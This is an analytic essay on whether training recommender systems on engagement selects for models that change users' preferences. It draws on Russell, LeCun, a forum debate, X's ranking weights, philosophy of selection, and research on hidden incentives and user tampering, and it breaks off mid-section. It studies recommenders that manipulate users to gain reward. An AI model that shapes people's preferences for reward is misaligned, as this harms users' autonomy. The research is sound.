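# Does training recommender systems on engagement select for changing users' preferences?

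## The claim that recommenders learn to change their users

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items (posts, videos, articles) to show each user of an online service. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X. Most of them rank items by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to do something the service can record, such as click, like, reply, share or keep watching. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that systems trained this way learn to change the people who use them. He said they push users toward extreme political views because people with extreme views are easier to predict, and so easier to get clicks from. His critics say a feed might fill up with extreme content simply because people click on it.

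The disagreement is about why training produces one recommender rather than another, but much of the evidence people cite doesn't address that question. A study can show that a feed changed its users' opinions, or exposed them to many hostile posts, without establishing whether training favoured that feed *because* it changes people.

### How an engagement-trained recommender works

Platform managers care about advertising revenue and about retention, meaning whether users keep coming back over weeks or months. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, points out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nobody has a good way to measure how putting one post at the top of a user's feed affects either one much later, whereas every post brings immediate feedback about whether the user engaged with it. So almost every social media platform ranks posts by predicted engagement, using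 it as a stand-in for revenue and retention.

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Documentation that X (2026) released in May describes how the system assembles the "For You" feed. When a user opens the app, the system gathers recent posts by accounts the user follows, along with posts from other accounts that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked accounts. A transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) then reads the user's engagement history and estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. Most of these actions are positive, such as liking, replying, reposting,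 clicking, watching a video, lingering on the post or following its author. The four negative ones are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

In the textbook version of the method, the model learns these probabilities from a log of posts that users saw and how each user responded. For each record, the model estimates the probability *p* of, say, a like. If the user did like the post, the error is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. If the user did not, the error is −log(1 − *p*). Gradient descent then shifts each of the model's internal parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with the next batch of records. This makes the model's estimates more accurate. The system favors posts likely to get clicks only afterward, when a ranking rule puts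 the posts with the highest estimates on top.

X's ranking rule is a weighted sum:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

In August X added the weights from its working system, along with training code. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, listed them for the Russian site SecurityLab. Among them:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
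| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Sharing by copied link | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Some readers took the last row to mean that one report cancels out 468 likes. According to Antipov, X's developers added a correction the next day, explaining that the weights multiply the probabilities that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports. A report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would have almost no effect without a very large weight.

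In an example with invented probabilities, a user has a 5% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. The photo's score is 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.002 = 0.035. The same user has only a 2% chance of liking an angry political post but a 1% chance of replying, so that post scores 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 and ranks above the photo. If there is also a 0.02% chance that the user reports the angry post, its score drops by 0.0468 to 0.0132, and it ranks below the photo. After scoring the posts, X shrinks the scores of repeated posts by one author, multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and spreads similar posts apart.

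The table lists only things the viewer does with the post on the screen or its author. The formula has no term for whether the viewer opens the app tomorrow or clicks on other posts next month, so a post that made its readers keener to click in future would score no higher for it. That does not settle Russell's claim, even for X. We can't tell from the formula why somebody chose those weights, and the model learns from the behaviour of people whom earlier versions of the feed may already have affected. The code is also limited as evidence because, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, two models that learn from the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two that learn from different data with the same algorithm. We can tell from X's weights what its feed ranks on, but not whether the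 trained model sends people extreme posts.

### Russell's argument in five premises

Russell's passage drew a careful challenge on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good. A user of the site, zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quoted it at length and asked whether anyone had evidence for it. In the passage, Russell first considers the obvious way for a recommender to maximise clicks, which is to show people things they like to click on, and rejects it. "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," he writes. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

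1. Engineers train the recommender to maximise clicks.
2. The items it shows can change users' preferences.
3. People with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on.
4. A recommender gets more clicks out of predictable users.
5. Training finds the recommendations that make users more extreme, and reinforces them because they raise clicks.

The conclusion is that training favours extreme content (here, content far from the middle of the political scale) because that content changes users in ways that raise later engagement. We can call this the preference-shaping explanation. Russell goes further and lists the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of NATO among the consequences. Those are claims about the size of the social effect, and one can reject them while accepting all five premises.

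Premise 4 needs a small repair, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but gives a click-maximiser no clicks. The premise should instead describe a user whose clicks are concentrated on an identifiable kind of item, so that the recommender can serve that kind and skip the rest. With that repair, it is plausible. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok; "people are just not that predictable," he writes. A recommender that could make them more predictable in this way could therefore gain much more engagement. But the same figures also suggest that these systems are crude at predicting what individuals will do. Narayanan thinks they are accurate mainly in the aggregate, while Russell's mechanism seems to require some ability to predict how particular people respond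 over time.

### What Facebook was optimising

Yann LeCun, then a senior AI researcher at Facebook, disputed premise 1 in a public argument with Russell on Facebook in October 2019 (The Next Web, 2019). According to the transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clickthroughs "several years ago" and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the debate. He added that it had also taken measures against clickbait and had favoured content shared by friends over content straight from publishers. LeCun saw this as an ordinary case of engineers noticing a bad side effect and changing the objective.

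LeCun was speaking about his own employer, but his account broadly matches what others have found. Narayanan, working partly from leaked company documents, describes Facebook's move in 2018 to "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of predicted likes, reactions, comments and reshares, adjusted for how close the user is to the poster. YouTube had replaced click-through rate with expected watch time in 2012. So premise 1, taken literally, was out of date for two of the largest platforms when *Human Compatible* appeared.

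Russell replied that LeCun "makes my point for me". He argued that Facebook stopped optimising for clicks because they were the wrong objective, and that the company had put this objective into a system that reaches billions of people for hours every day. He assumed that Facebook was still optimising some fixed objective, only a different one. He seems to be right about this, which preserves the general form of his argument. "Comments and reshares" can replace "clicks" in premise 1, and the other premises can be restated to match.

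But the move away from optimising for clicks is weak evidence for the rest of Russell's claim, because an objective can be bad for reasons unrelated to changing users' preferences. Narayanan recounts that YouTube's click-through objective filled the site with sexualised thumbnails, which required only that people click on them. The new Facebook metric went wrong in a similar way. By 2019 the company had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and posts that provoked outrage were gaining reach. That is evidence about what the feed showed. It is equally consistent with Russell's account and with the view that outrage draws comments immediately, without changing users' preferences.

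### Is the effect big enough to matter?

zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, and doubted that present ones do. Making a person more predictable is hard. Any gain from it, he suspected, would disappear beneath random variation in what people click and beneath the much larger gain from simply showing them what they already like.

He also questioned whether some apparent cases of premise 2 involve preferences at all. If a recommender introduces someone to a YouTube channel they had never heard of, they may well click on the channel's next video. They have become more predictable, which benefits the recommender, but only because they now know about the channel. Russell's claim requires a change in preferences, meaning a change in what a person would choose from a fixed set of items with fixed information. Ozzie Gooen, another participant,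 thought this distinction was unclear, and asked whether groups that divide over abortion differ in information or in preferences. He thought it fairly clear that news organisations change what people want, and that recommenders which steer people to such news would therefore do so too. zdgroff answered that most of the evidence about news channels is anecdotal, and that it is hard to separate the channels' effects from differences in who chooses to watch them.

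zdgroff's more interesting reply was that the immediate results of recommending videos must add up to far more than the videos' effect on a person's later behaviour. News channels presumably change people through prolonged exposure, so a recommender would have to recommend that sort of video repeatedly, and each recommendation immediately either earns a click or doesn't.

The gain from changing a user's tastes could be larger or smaller than the immediate gain in clicks, depending on how long the change lasts. To use made-up numbers, suppose a user must see 100 extreme videos before their tastes shift, and clicks on 6% of them, against 5% for milder ones. The immediate gain is one click. If the shift then raises the user's click rate from 5% to 5.1% over the next 10,000 recommendations, it adds ten clicks. zdgroff's worry about noise is more convincing. Someone who clicks on 5% of 10,000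 recommendations will typically land about 22 clicks above or below 500 by luck alone, which is enough to hide ten extra clicks. Averaging over 10,000 such users reduces the variation to about 0.2 clicks, so the effect becomes obvious, but only if training adds up clicks over all 10,000 later recommendations and traces them back to the 100 videos. Training that uses only the immediate response doesn't count the ten extra clicks.

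### Would training select the same model anyway?

The most fundamental reply came from reallyeli, another participant in zdgroff's thread, who asked why anyone should prefer Russell's explanation to a simpler one: people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them (the immediate-click explanation). zdgroff agreed that this was simpler and said that Russell seemed to have some reason for rejecting it, but zdgroff could not figure out what the reason was.

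The immediate-click explanation is compatible with users changing. reallyeli was willing to suppose that the content makes people more radical, which leads them to click on more of it, in a self-reinforcing cycle. But he denied that anyone had seen evidence that the algorithm shows the content because it radicalises people. A finding that recommenders radicalise people would therefore support premise 2 without favouring either explanation.

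reallyeli first framed his point as being about whether an algorithm radicalises people "intentionally". SamClarke objected that it is unclear whether any deployed model can be said to have goals, and that Russell's claim does not require them, because if changing users is a good way to minimise the training error, training will tend to produce a model that does it. reallyeli agreed to drop the word and asked a better question. If feeding people extreme political content did *not* make their views more predictable, would training select a model that fed them less of it? The counterfactual test is to ask whether training would select the same model if the effect on preferences were removed and everything else stayed the same. reallyeli guessed that it would select the same model, since extreme content also gets clicks in the short term, but he added that he might be wrong.

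LeCun also objected to premise 5. In the 2019 debate, he told Russell that current systems learn *in advance* to optimise an objective and then carry out the task without regard to it, so they cannot discover new strategies once deployed. This counts against Russell's description of an algorithm that behaves "like any rational entity", but less strongly against SamClarke's version, in which all the selection happens during training. Russell was more specific in the debate than in the book. He warned about reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, often including reward that arrives many steps later. He said that such a system, when it deals with people, will find out how to manipulate them.

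Flodorner pointed zdgroff to a paper in which Facebook used deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. Flodorner became noticeably more worried after reading it, but admitted that the paper left it unclear whether a method with no foresight would have done as well. In the same thread, nora thought the answer depended on whether human preferences are malleable in the way Russell says, and whether recommenders are powerful enough to detect this malleability. She thought both were probably true. If they are, the pressure Russell describes is real, provided the training method can respond to later clicks.

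### How little of this rests on data

In 2021 Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, reviewed the widely read arguments for worrying about recommenders and was not persuaded. He objected mainly to people holding the conclusions with great confidence based on armchair reasoning, and less to the conclusions themselves. He gave such reasoning hardly any weight on a question involving billions of very different users, and said he would let even middling data overrule it. He also argued that companies changing course doesn't show their critics were right, since companies do this when enough people complain, whether or not the problem is serious. Shah was responding to the technology critic Tristan Harris, but this objection applies about as well to Russell's answer to LeCun.

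In February 2026, Nature Asia's press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) announced a study of nearly 5,000 X users, which suggests that switching on the "For You" feed may change people's political opinions. The study is relevant to premise 2, but it doesn't address why X's training produced that feed.

The answer depends partly on whether users are more likely to click on extreme content than on milder content when they see it. If they are much more likely to, training on clicks will favour extreme content whether or not it changes preferences, and reallyeli's guess is probably right. If they are equally or less likely to, and recommenders still come to favour it, the immediate-click explanation is doubtful. reallyeli suggested a related experiment, which would offer an algorithm one item that people are likely to click on and another that they are less likely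 to click on but that polarises those who do, and see which it learns to recommend.

It also matters whether seeing such content changes what people would choose from the same menu with the same information, how long the change lasts, and whether they click more or less afterward. Studies of users can't establish whether anything in how a company trains its recommender, or chooses between versions of it, credits a recommendation with clicks that come weeks later. If nothing does, premise 5 fails even if premises 2, 3 and 4 are all true.

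## What it would mean for training to select for changing preferences

Russell's conclusion bundles together three claims:

- The recommender changes its users' preferences.
- It would get more engagement by changing them than by leaving them alone.
- Training produced this recommender, rather than another, because it changes them.

Each of these can be true when the next one is false. Suppose a video service fills its home page with woodworking tutorials, and thousands of viewers take up woodworking. Offered the same videos as a year ago, they now choose the lathe review over the football highlights, so their preferences have changed. But they also spend their evenings woodworking instead of watching videos, so the service loses watch time.

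Suppose instead that the new woodworkers watch far more videos than they used to. This benefits the service, but it may have nothing to do with why the service has this recommender. Perhaps the company trained it to predict the next click, and people who had never done any woodworking often clicked on tutorials. The extra viewing came months after training had finished, and nobody went back to look at it.

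### Selection for and selection of

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), a book about evolutionary theory, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished what a process selects from what it selects for. A passage from the same year, reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model (2017), illustrates this with his young son's toy. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of plastic discs, with holes that get smaller from each disc to the one below. When the cylinder is shaken, the balls drop until they reach holes too small for them, so the smallest balls end up at the bottom. Balls of the same size also have the same colour, and the smallest are black. Sober says that the toy selects *for* small balls and not for black ones, even though the balls it selects are black.

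Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if organisms with it do better on average than those without it, for whatever reason. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise, and the two occur together. To find out which one helps the animal, Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, suggests stopping the heart from pumping while letting it thump, then muffling the thump while letting it pump.

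Sober was replying to Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who held that natural selection, being mindless, cannot distinguish between two traits that always occur together. Sober agrees that selection is mindless, but argues that mindless processes still have causal properties, which experiments can reveal. Fodor had conceded the point for the toy. In his retelling, where round marbles pass through round holes and happen to be red, he accepts that the toy selects for shape, because only round marbles can get through. Likewise, what a recommender's training method can select for depends on how the method works, which one can often find out without guessing at anybody's purposes.

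Training might compare many candidate models and pick one that shows a lot of hostile posts about politics. People click on these posts as soon as they see them, and over the following months the posts make them more partisan. Showing hostile posts is like having a heart, and the clicks and the partisanship are like the heart's two effects. There was certainly selection *of* a model that changes its users, but there was selection *for* changing them only if that change raised the score by which training compared the models.

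Sober's definition of an adaptation fits the dispute even better. A trait is an adaptation for doing something if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it did that thing. Russell and his critics can agree that training selected for showing hostile posts while disagreeing about what showing them is an adaptation for.

The effect on users could even reduce engagement. A gene with one helpful and one harmful effect can spread because of the helpful one. Similarly, hostile posts might attract clicks this week but drive readers away after a year, and a training method that counts only this week's clicks would still favour them.

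Engineers mostly use gradient descent to adjust a single model many times, rather than holding contests between finished models. We can still treat each adjustment as a small contest between the model before it and the model after it, and ask which property of the adjusted model made it better.

### Stating the counterfactual test

reallyeli's question in zdgroff's thread, whether training would select the same model if the content changed nobody, is the right sort of question. But to answer it we have to say what stays the same when we remove the preference effect (the causal effect of showing an item on the user's later preferences).

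Suppose recommendations had never changed users' preferences at any point in the service's history. The self-reinforcing cycle that reallyeli described, between clicking on extreme content and becoming more extreme, would never have started. Users would have stayed moderate, and a model trained on this year's clicks might well show them milder posts. By this test, training would have selected a different model, which seems to support Russell even though training never favoured a model for changing anyone. It favoured models that suited the users at the time, whose preferences earlier models had already changed.

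To avoid this false positive, the test needs to be narrower:

1. Take the users as they are when a round of training begins, with whatever preferences they have by then.
2. Keep the candidate models, the training method and each user's immediate response to each item as they are.
3. Remove only the effect of a candidate's own recommendations on the preferences that users bring to later recommendations.
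4. Ask whether training would still pick the same model.

For a candidate model *m*, let *N*(*m*) be the engagement that training would credit to it if users' preferences stayed as they were at the start. Let *L*(*m*) be the extra engagement that training credits to it because it changed those preferences. *L*(*m*) can be negative, and it is zero for every model if training doesn't count later engagement. If training works perfectly, it selects the model with the highest *N*(*m*) + *L*(*m*). The test is whether the same model also has the highest *N*(*m*).

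### When both causes favour the same model

If a different model has the highest *N*(*m*), the preference effect decided the outcome. Even if the same model has the highest *N*(*m*), the preference effect may have contributed to the outcome.

Suppose there are only two candidates, *H*, which shows hostile political posts, and *M*, which shows milder ones. The lead of *H* over *M* is

[*N*(*H*) − *N*(*M*)] + [*L*(*H*) − *L*(*M*)]

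and suppose both brackets are positive. If we remove the preference effect, *H* still wins on immediate clicks. If we remove the advantage in immediate clicks instead, *H* still wins on later engagement. Going by the test, neither of them explains why *H* won. But there is nothing else that could explain it!

Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Sober mentions it as a possible problem for the simple view that an effect would not have happened without its cause. His definition of *selection for* avoids most of this problem because it depends on whether a trait improves success, and a trait can do that without changing who wins. A runner who wins by ten seconds in new shoes that saved her one second would have won in her old ones, but the new shoes still made her faster. Similarly, training selects for changing preferences whenever *L*(*m*) adds to the score of the models that change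 them, even if the same model would have won without it. If the test comes out negative, we learn only that the preference effect wasn't decisive.

So a better question is how much of the winner's lead comes from each cause. The preference effect's share is *L*(*H*) − *L*(*M*), divided by the whole lead. If *H* leads by ten clicks per user, and nine of those are immediate, the share is a tenth. If hostile posts get fewer clicks at first but more than make up for it later, the share is more than one. This is the case in which the counterfactual test would have detected the preference effect. If training ignores later engagement, the share is zero however much the users change, and the immediate-click explanation is correct.

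Philosophers disagree about whether one cause of an event can contribute more than another. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, observe that philosophers sometimes claim causal contribution comes in degrees. Others deny this for the causes of particular events. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, in *Degrees of Token Causality*, defend degrees against them, partly because degrees give scientists useful information. I doubt this debate matters much here, since a training score is a number and we are asking where parts of it came from. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle subject to both gravity and electricity. In classical physics, we can work out which contributes more to its acceleration, because Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law gives the electrical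 force.

But clicks may not separate as neatly as forces. If a hostile article changes only the people who open it, removing its immediate appeal would also remove the later engagement that comes from changing them. There is then no uniquely correct way to divide the credit between immediate appeal and the preference effect. The formula above still shows how much of the lead would vanish without the preference effect.

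Real models also differ by degrees. One might show hostile posts 10% of the time and another 11%. reallyeli asked whether training would select a model that showed *as much* extreme content, but then guessed that it would select "the same model", which is a different standard. Even a little credit for later engagement could move the best setting from 10% to 10.1%. That would strictly be a different model, but such a small change is probably not what Russell was worried about. Asking how far the setting would move is more informative.

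### Incentives the learner does not respond to

A similar set of distinctions comes from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. (Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's future data caused by the learner's own outputs.) They consider a recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by making better predictions, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. They describe an incentive towards some behaviour with four terms:

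- The incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is *revealed* to the learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than by chance.
- It is *hidden* from the learner if the learner would not.
- The learner has *pursued* it if it actually behaves that way.

The most familiar hidden incentive in machine learning involves test data. A model could get a better test score by memorising the test set, so the incentive exists, but engineers hide it by keeping the test set out of training.

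In another example from Krueger and colleagues, some types of user are easier to predict than others, which gives a recommender an incentive to drive the others away. A myopic learner, which is rewarded only for immediate results, never gets feedback about who comes back, so the incentive is hidden from it. The incentive might be revealed to an outer loop, meaning a process that chooses among trained models or settings by their results, because those results depend on who came back. Even then, the system might not pursue it, because it may be too hard to learn which recommendations drive people away, or some other way of improving may work better.

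In this example, the average user becomes more predictable because moderate users leave and predictable ones stay. A company's user base could therefore become more extreme, and the company could profit from that, without anyone's preferences changing.

In these terms, saying that a recommender would gain by changing its users means that the incentive is present. The definitions of "revealed" and "pursued" are too loose to capture the further claim that training selected the recommender because it changes its users. Suppose again that hostile posts both get immediate clicks and make their readers more partisan. A myopic learner will reliably learn to show the posts, and so will reliably make people more partisan. Taken literally, the definitions then imply that the incentive to change people is revealed to a learner that gets no credit for changing them. Krueger and colleagues clearly don't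 intend this, since they use myopic learners as their example of how to hide an incentive. Their simplest experiments avoid the problem because the behaviour that increases later reward reduces immediate reward. Hostile posts may not reduce immediate engagement, so we still need to ask what share of their advantage comes from later engagement.

### What a causal diagram can establish

A diagram can often show whether an incentive could be present at all. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams, which have three types of node connected by arrows. Decision nodes represent what the system chooses, utility nodes represent what it is supposed to maximise, and structure nodes represent everything else that matters. An arrow into a decision node represents information the system has when it decides, and any other arrow represents a causal influence.

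In one of their examples, a system chooses a series of posts to show a user, relying on a model of the user's original opinions, in order to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks along two routes:

posts to show → clicks

posts to show → influenced user opinions → clicks

The system has what they call an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions if its choice of posts can affect clicks *by way of* those opinions. To make this precise, let *U* be the number of clicks under the system's policy, the rule by which it turns what it knows about a user into posts to show. Let *d* be some selection of posts, and let *O*(*d*) be the opinions the user would hold after seeing *d*. Then *U*(*O*(*d*)) is the number of clicks if the user has those opinions but sees the posts that the policy actually selects. There is a control incentive on opinions if, for every optimal policy,

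E[*U*(*O*(*d*))] ≠ E[*U*]

where E is the average, given what the system knows about the user when it decides. Suppose the best policy is to show someone apolitical posts. Keep those posts, but give the person the opinions they would have had after seeing political ones. If they would now click more, or less, then opinions are one of the means by which the choice of posts affects clicks.

This definition excludes side effects. Even if every optimal policy changed people's opinions, there would be no control incentive if opinions had no influence on clicks. The change in opinions would be a side effect, as the heart's thumping is a side effect of pumping blood.

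Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to a utility node. The path through opinions above meets this condition. Much like Russell, they suggest that a recommender might get more clicks by showing posts that induce strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

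This diagram alone doesn't show that a recommender changes people because doing so increases its reward. Under the theorem, a path means only that the incentive exists for some way of filling in the numbers, which need not be the true one. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) explains that these diagrams can establish that such a goal is possibly present or that it is definitely absent. Absence is the more useful finding, because without a path there is no incentive whatever the numbers are. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't help compare the strength of different incentives, so we can't use a diagram to measure the share of a model's advantage that comes from changing users.

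The definition also concerns *optimal* policies, and a trained model may be far from optimal. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons a system might not pursue an incentive it has: too little data, training or capacity, or getting stuck at a policy that no small adjustment improves, even though a very different policy would do better. A preference effect seems easy to miss when it takes months to appear and millions of clicks vary for other reasons.

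Most importantly, somebody has to decide what to put in the diagram. Carroll and colleagues present one in which a recommender repeatedly observes the user's state, shows a post and receives a reward. If the system maximises the sum of the rewards, it has an incentive to influence the user's future states. If it maximises each reward separately, rewards from later posts don't count towards the present decision, so it has no incentive to increase them by influencing the user's future states. The users and posts could be identical in both cases. X's ranking formula, which scores a post only on what the viewer will do with that post or its author, resembles the separate-rewards case, although we can't tell from this how X chose the weights.

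Even the node for opinions is questionable. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person's preferences are hard to separate cleanly from their beliefs, and Ozzie Gooen made the same complaint about views on abortion. If a post changes what someone believes about a candidate, and they then click on different articles, a diagram with a single node for "opinions" will contain a path whether or not any preference has changed.

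### Selection without intentions

Some people think it is misguided to talk about a recommender's incentives, because a recommender doesn't intend anything. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers this as an objection to holding AI systems to the same standard of manipulation as people. It answers that a recommender may have a built-in incentive to make users more predictable, that a designer's intention can count as the system's, and that courts could ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as they do for negligence. The last two answers may well help a court decide who is liable, but they don't help explain why training produced one model rather than another, since a designer with innocent intentions could set up training that rewards changing people.

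Carroll and colleagues define intent without making claims about minds. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. A model that only estimates the probability of a click on each post probably doesn't intend to change anyone in this sense. But an outer loop could still have selected that model over others because it changed people in ways that made them come back more often. Training can select for changing preferences without producing anything that plans to change them, just as evolution selected for hearts that pump blood even though hearts don't plan.

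This is why it matters where we look for signs of a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts something as an agent, roughly, if it would have followed a different policy had its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider. If heaters started cooling rooms, thermostats already on people's walls would carry on as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built them differently. So a thermostat counts as an agent only when taken together with its design process. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, the paper concludes that the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't, because nothing updates the policy after training.

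In the counterfactual test, we have to remove the preference effect *before* training. If we gave a finished recommender users whose opinions never change, it would still respond to the same user histories with the same posts, and we would learn nothing about why it shows them. LeCun was right that a system that has finished learning won't discover new strategies, but that doesn't tell us which strategies training favoured.

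When reallyeli gave up the word "intentionally", his first suggestion was broader than the counterfactual test. He proposed asking what best explains why this model, rather than another, minimises the loss during training, and whether that explanation involves changing users' preferences. The counterfactual was one experiment that could help answer this. I think the broader question is better because an explanation can have more than one part. If the preference effect supplied a tenth of the selected model's advantage over other models, it belongs in the explanation as a minor part. It can belong there only if later engagement from users the model had changed somehow counted in training.

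## What a training gradient responds to

Gradient descent adjusts each of a model's parameters according to how much the training score would change if that parameter went up slightly. Together, these rates of change make up the gradient. A recommendation's effect on someone's later preferences can influence training only if it affects the gradient. Whether it does depends on how the engineers define the score and what they hold fixed when they differentiate it, so the same users and posts can lead to different models.

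### Predicting clicks from a log

Suppose a company has a log of *n* past recommendations. Record *i* contains what the company knew about the user and the item, and a label *y*ᵢ, which is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. A model with parameters *θ* assigns the click a probability *p*ᵢ. Averaging the errors over the whole log gives the log loss:

*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*n*) Σ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

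If the model gets each probability by putting a raw score *z*ᵢ through the logistic function, *p*ᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*ᵢ)), the gradient is

∇*L*(*θ*) = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) ∇*z*ᵢ

Suppose the model gives a click a probability of 0.3. If the user clicks, the prediction minus the outcome is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, and training raises the score for similar records. If the user doesn't click, the difference is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, and training lowers the score. These corrections balance when the predicted probabilities match how often users click.

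The users, items and clicks in this formula are constants, because they are past data. The formula has no term for how a different *θ* would have changed what people saw, or what they would have wanted afterwards. It rewards accurate predictions rather than clicks. If people click on an extreme item 12% of the time and on a mild one 10% of the time, the best model predicts 0.12 and 0.10. The extreme item moves up only when the ranking rule sorts the two by predicted clicks.

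The model can still learn that people who have seen a lot of extreme items click on more of them, provided the log contains such people. It will then predict more clicks from them, and the ranking rule will send them more of the same. But each click counts only towards the prediction for the record in which it happened. Nothing goes back to the recommendation that made the user keener in the first place. (Pooling records from changed and unchanged users can also shift the predictions, again without any such credit.)

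Krueger and colleagues built a very small test of whether this holds in practice. A model has to predict two numbers, both of which are zero on average. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step. A model could therefore reduce its later errors by changing the data, but only by making a larger error now. Ordinary gradient descent almost never produced a model that did this.

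### Rewarding immediate clicks

Engineers can also skip the prediction step and train the policy itself. Write π(*a*|*s*) for the probability that the policy shows item *a* to a user in state *s*, where the state is whatever the system knows about the user. *θ* now stands for the policy's parameters. In the recommender that *Recency Dropout for Recurrent Recommender Systems* (2022) describes, a neural network summarises the user's history, and items that match the summary better get a higher probability. Let the reward *r* be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Myopic training adjusts *θ* to increase the average reward from the present recommendation, and its gradient is

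E[*r* ∇log π(*a*|*s*)]

where E averages over users and over the items the policy shows them. In effect, each click makes the policy likelier to show that item to similar users.

With only two items, and one parameter that controls the probability π of showing the extreme one, the gradient works out as

π(1 − π)(*q*ₑ − *q*ₘ)

if π is a logistic function of the parameter. Here *q*ₑ and *q*ₘ are the chances that the user clicks on the extreme and the mild item. Unlike the gradient of the log loss, this one does favour whatever gets more clicks. At 12% against 10%, training keeps raising π until the policy shows almost nothing but the extreme item. But the gradient takes users in the state in which they arrive. An item that will make them click more next week gets no help from that now.

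So a myopic policy and a good click predictor with a ranking rule on top will favour the same item, in both cases because it is likely to get an immediate click.

Setting a learner to count only immediate reward doesn't guarantee that its training is myopic. Krueger and colleagues also tested learners on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player cooperates or defects at each step against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point at the next step, so a player that counts only immediate reward should defect. REINFORCE, the standard method behind the gradient above, learned to defect when set to count only immediate reward. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and mostly takes the better one, had the same setting but kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

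This happened because the learner couldn't observe its previous move. It usually repeated that move, so it mostly cooperated just after having cooperated, when rewards were higher whichever move it made next. It therefore attributed the higher rewards to its current move. A recommender that can't detect which users its earlier recommendations have changed could make the same mistake, crediting extreme items for clicks that are due to the state of the users who see them.

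### Counting later clicks

Long-horizon training replaces the reward for a single recommendation with a sum that runs into the future. If *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, the recommendation made at that step gets the credit

*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. Putting this sum in place of *r* gives the recommendation's contribution to the gradient, which we can split in two:

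E[*r*ₜ ∇log π(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ)] + E[(γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …) ∇log π(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ)]

The left half is the myopic gradient again. The right half is the carry-over term, which credits a recommendation with later engagement. Every reward in this term has a factor of γ, so at γ = 0 the term vanishes and long-horizon training becomes myopic training.

On average, the carry-over term makes training respond only to later engagement that depends on today's recommendation, as Russell's argument requires. In any single update, the term also gives a recommendation credit for clicks that would have happened anyway. But the probabilities of showing the various items must add up to one, so making one item more likely makes others less likely. If the user would click just as much tomorrow whatever the recommender shows today, these changes cancel out on average.

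Many things besides preferences can make later engagement depend on today's recommendation. A funny video may keep someone in the app for another twenty minutes, during which they click on other things. Discovering a new channel, zdgroff's example, also leads to later clicks. The carry-over term adds all of these together with any preference effect. The term also counts against an item if people close the app after seeing it. So if a company trains with γ above zero, its training *can* select for changing preferences, but we'd still need to know how much of the later engagement comes from changed preferences.

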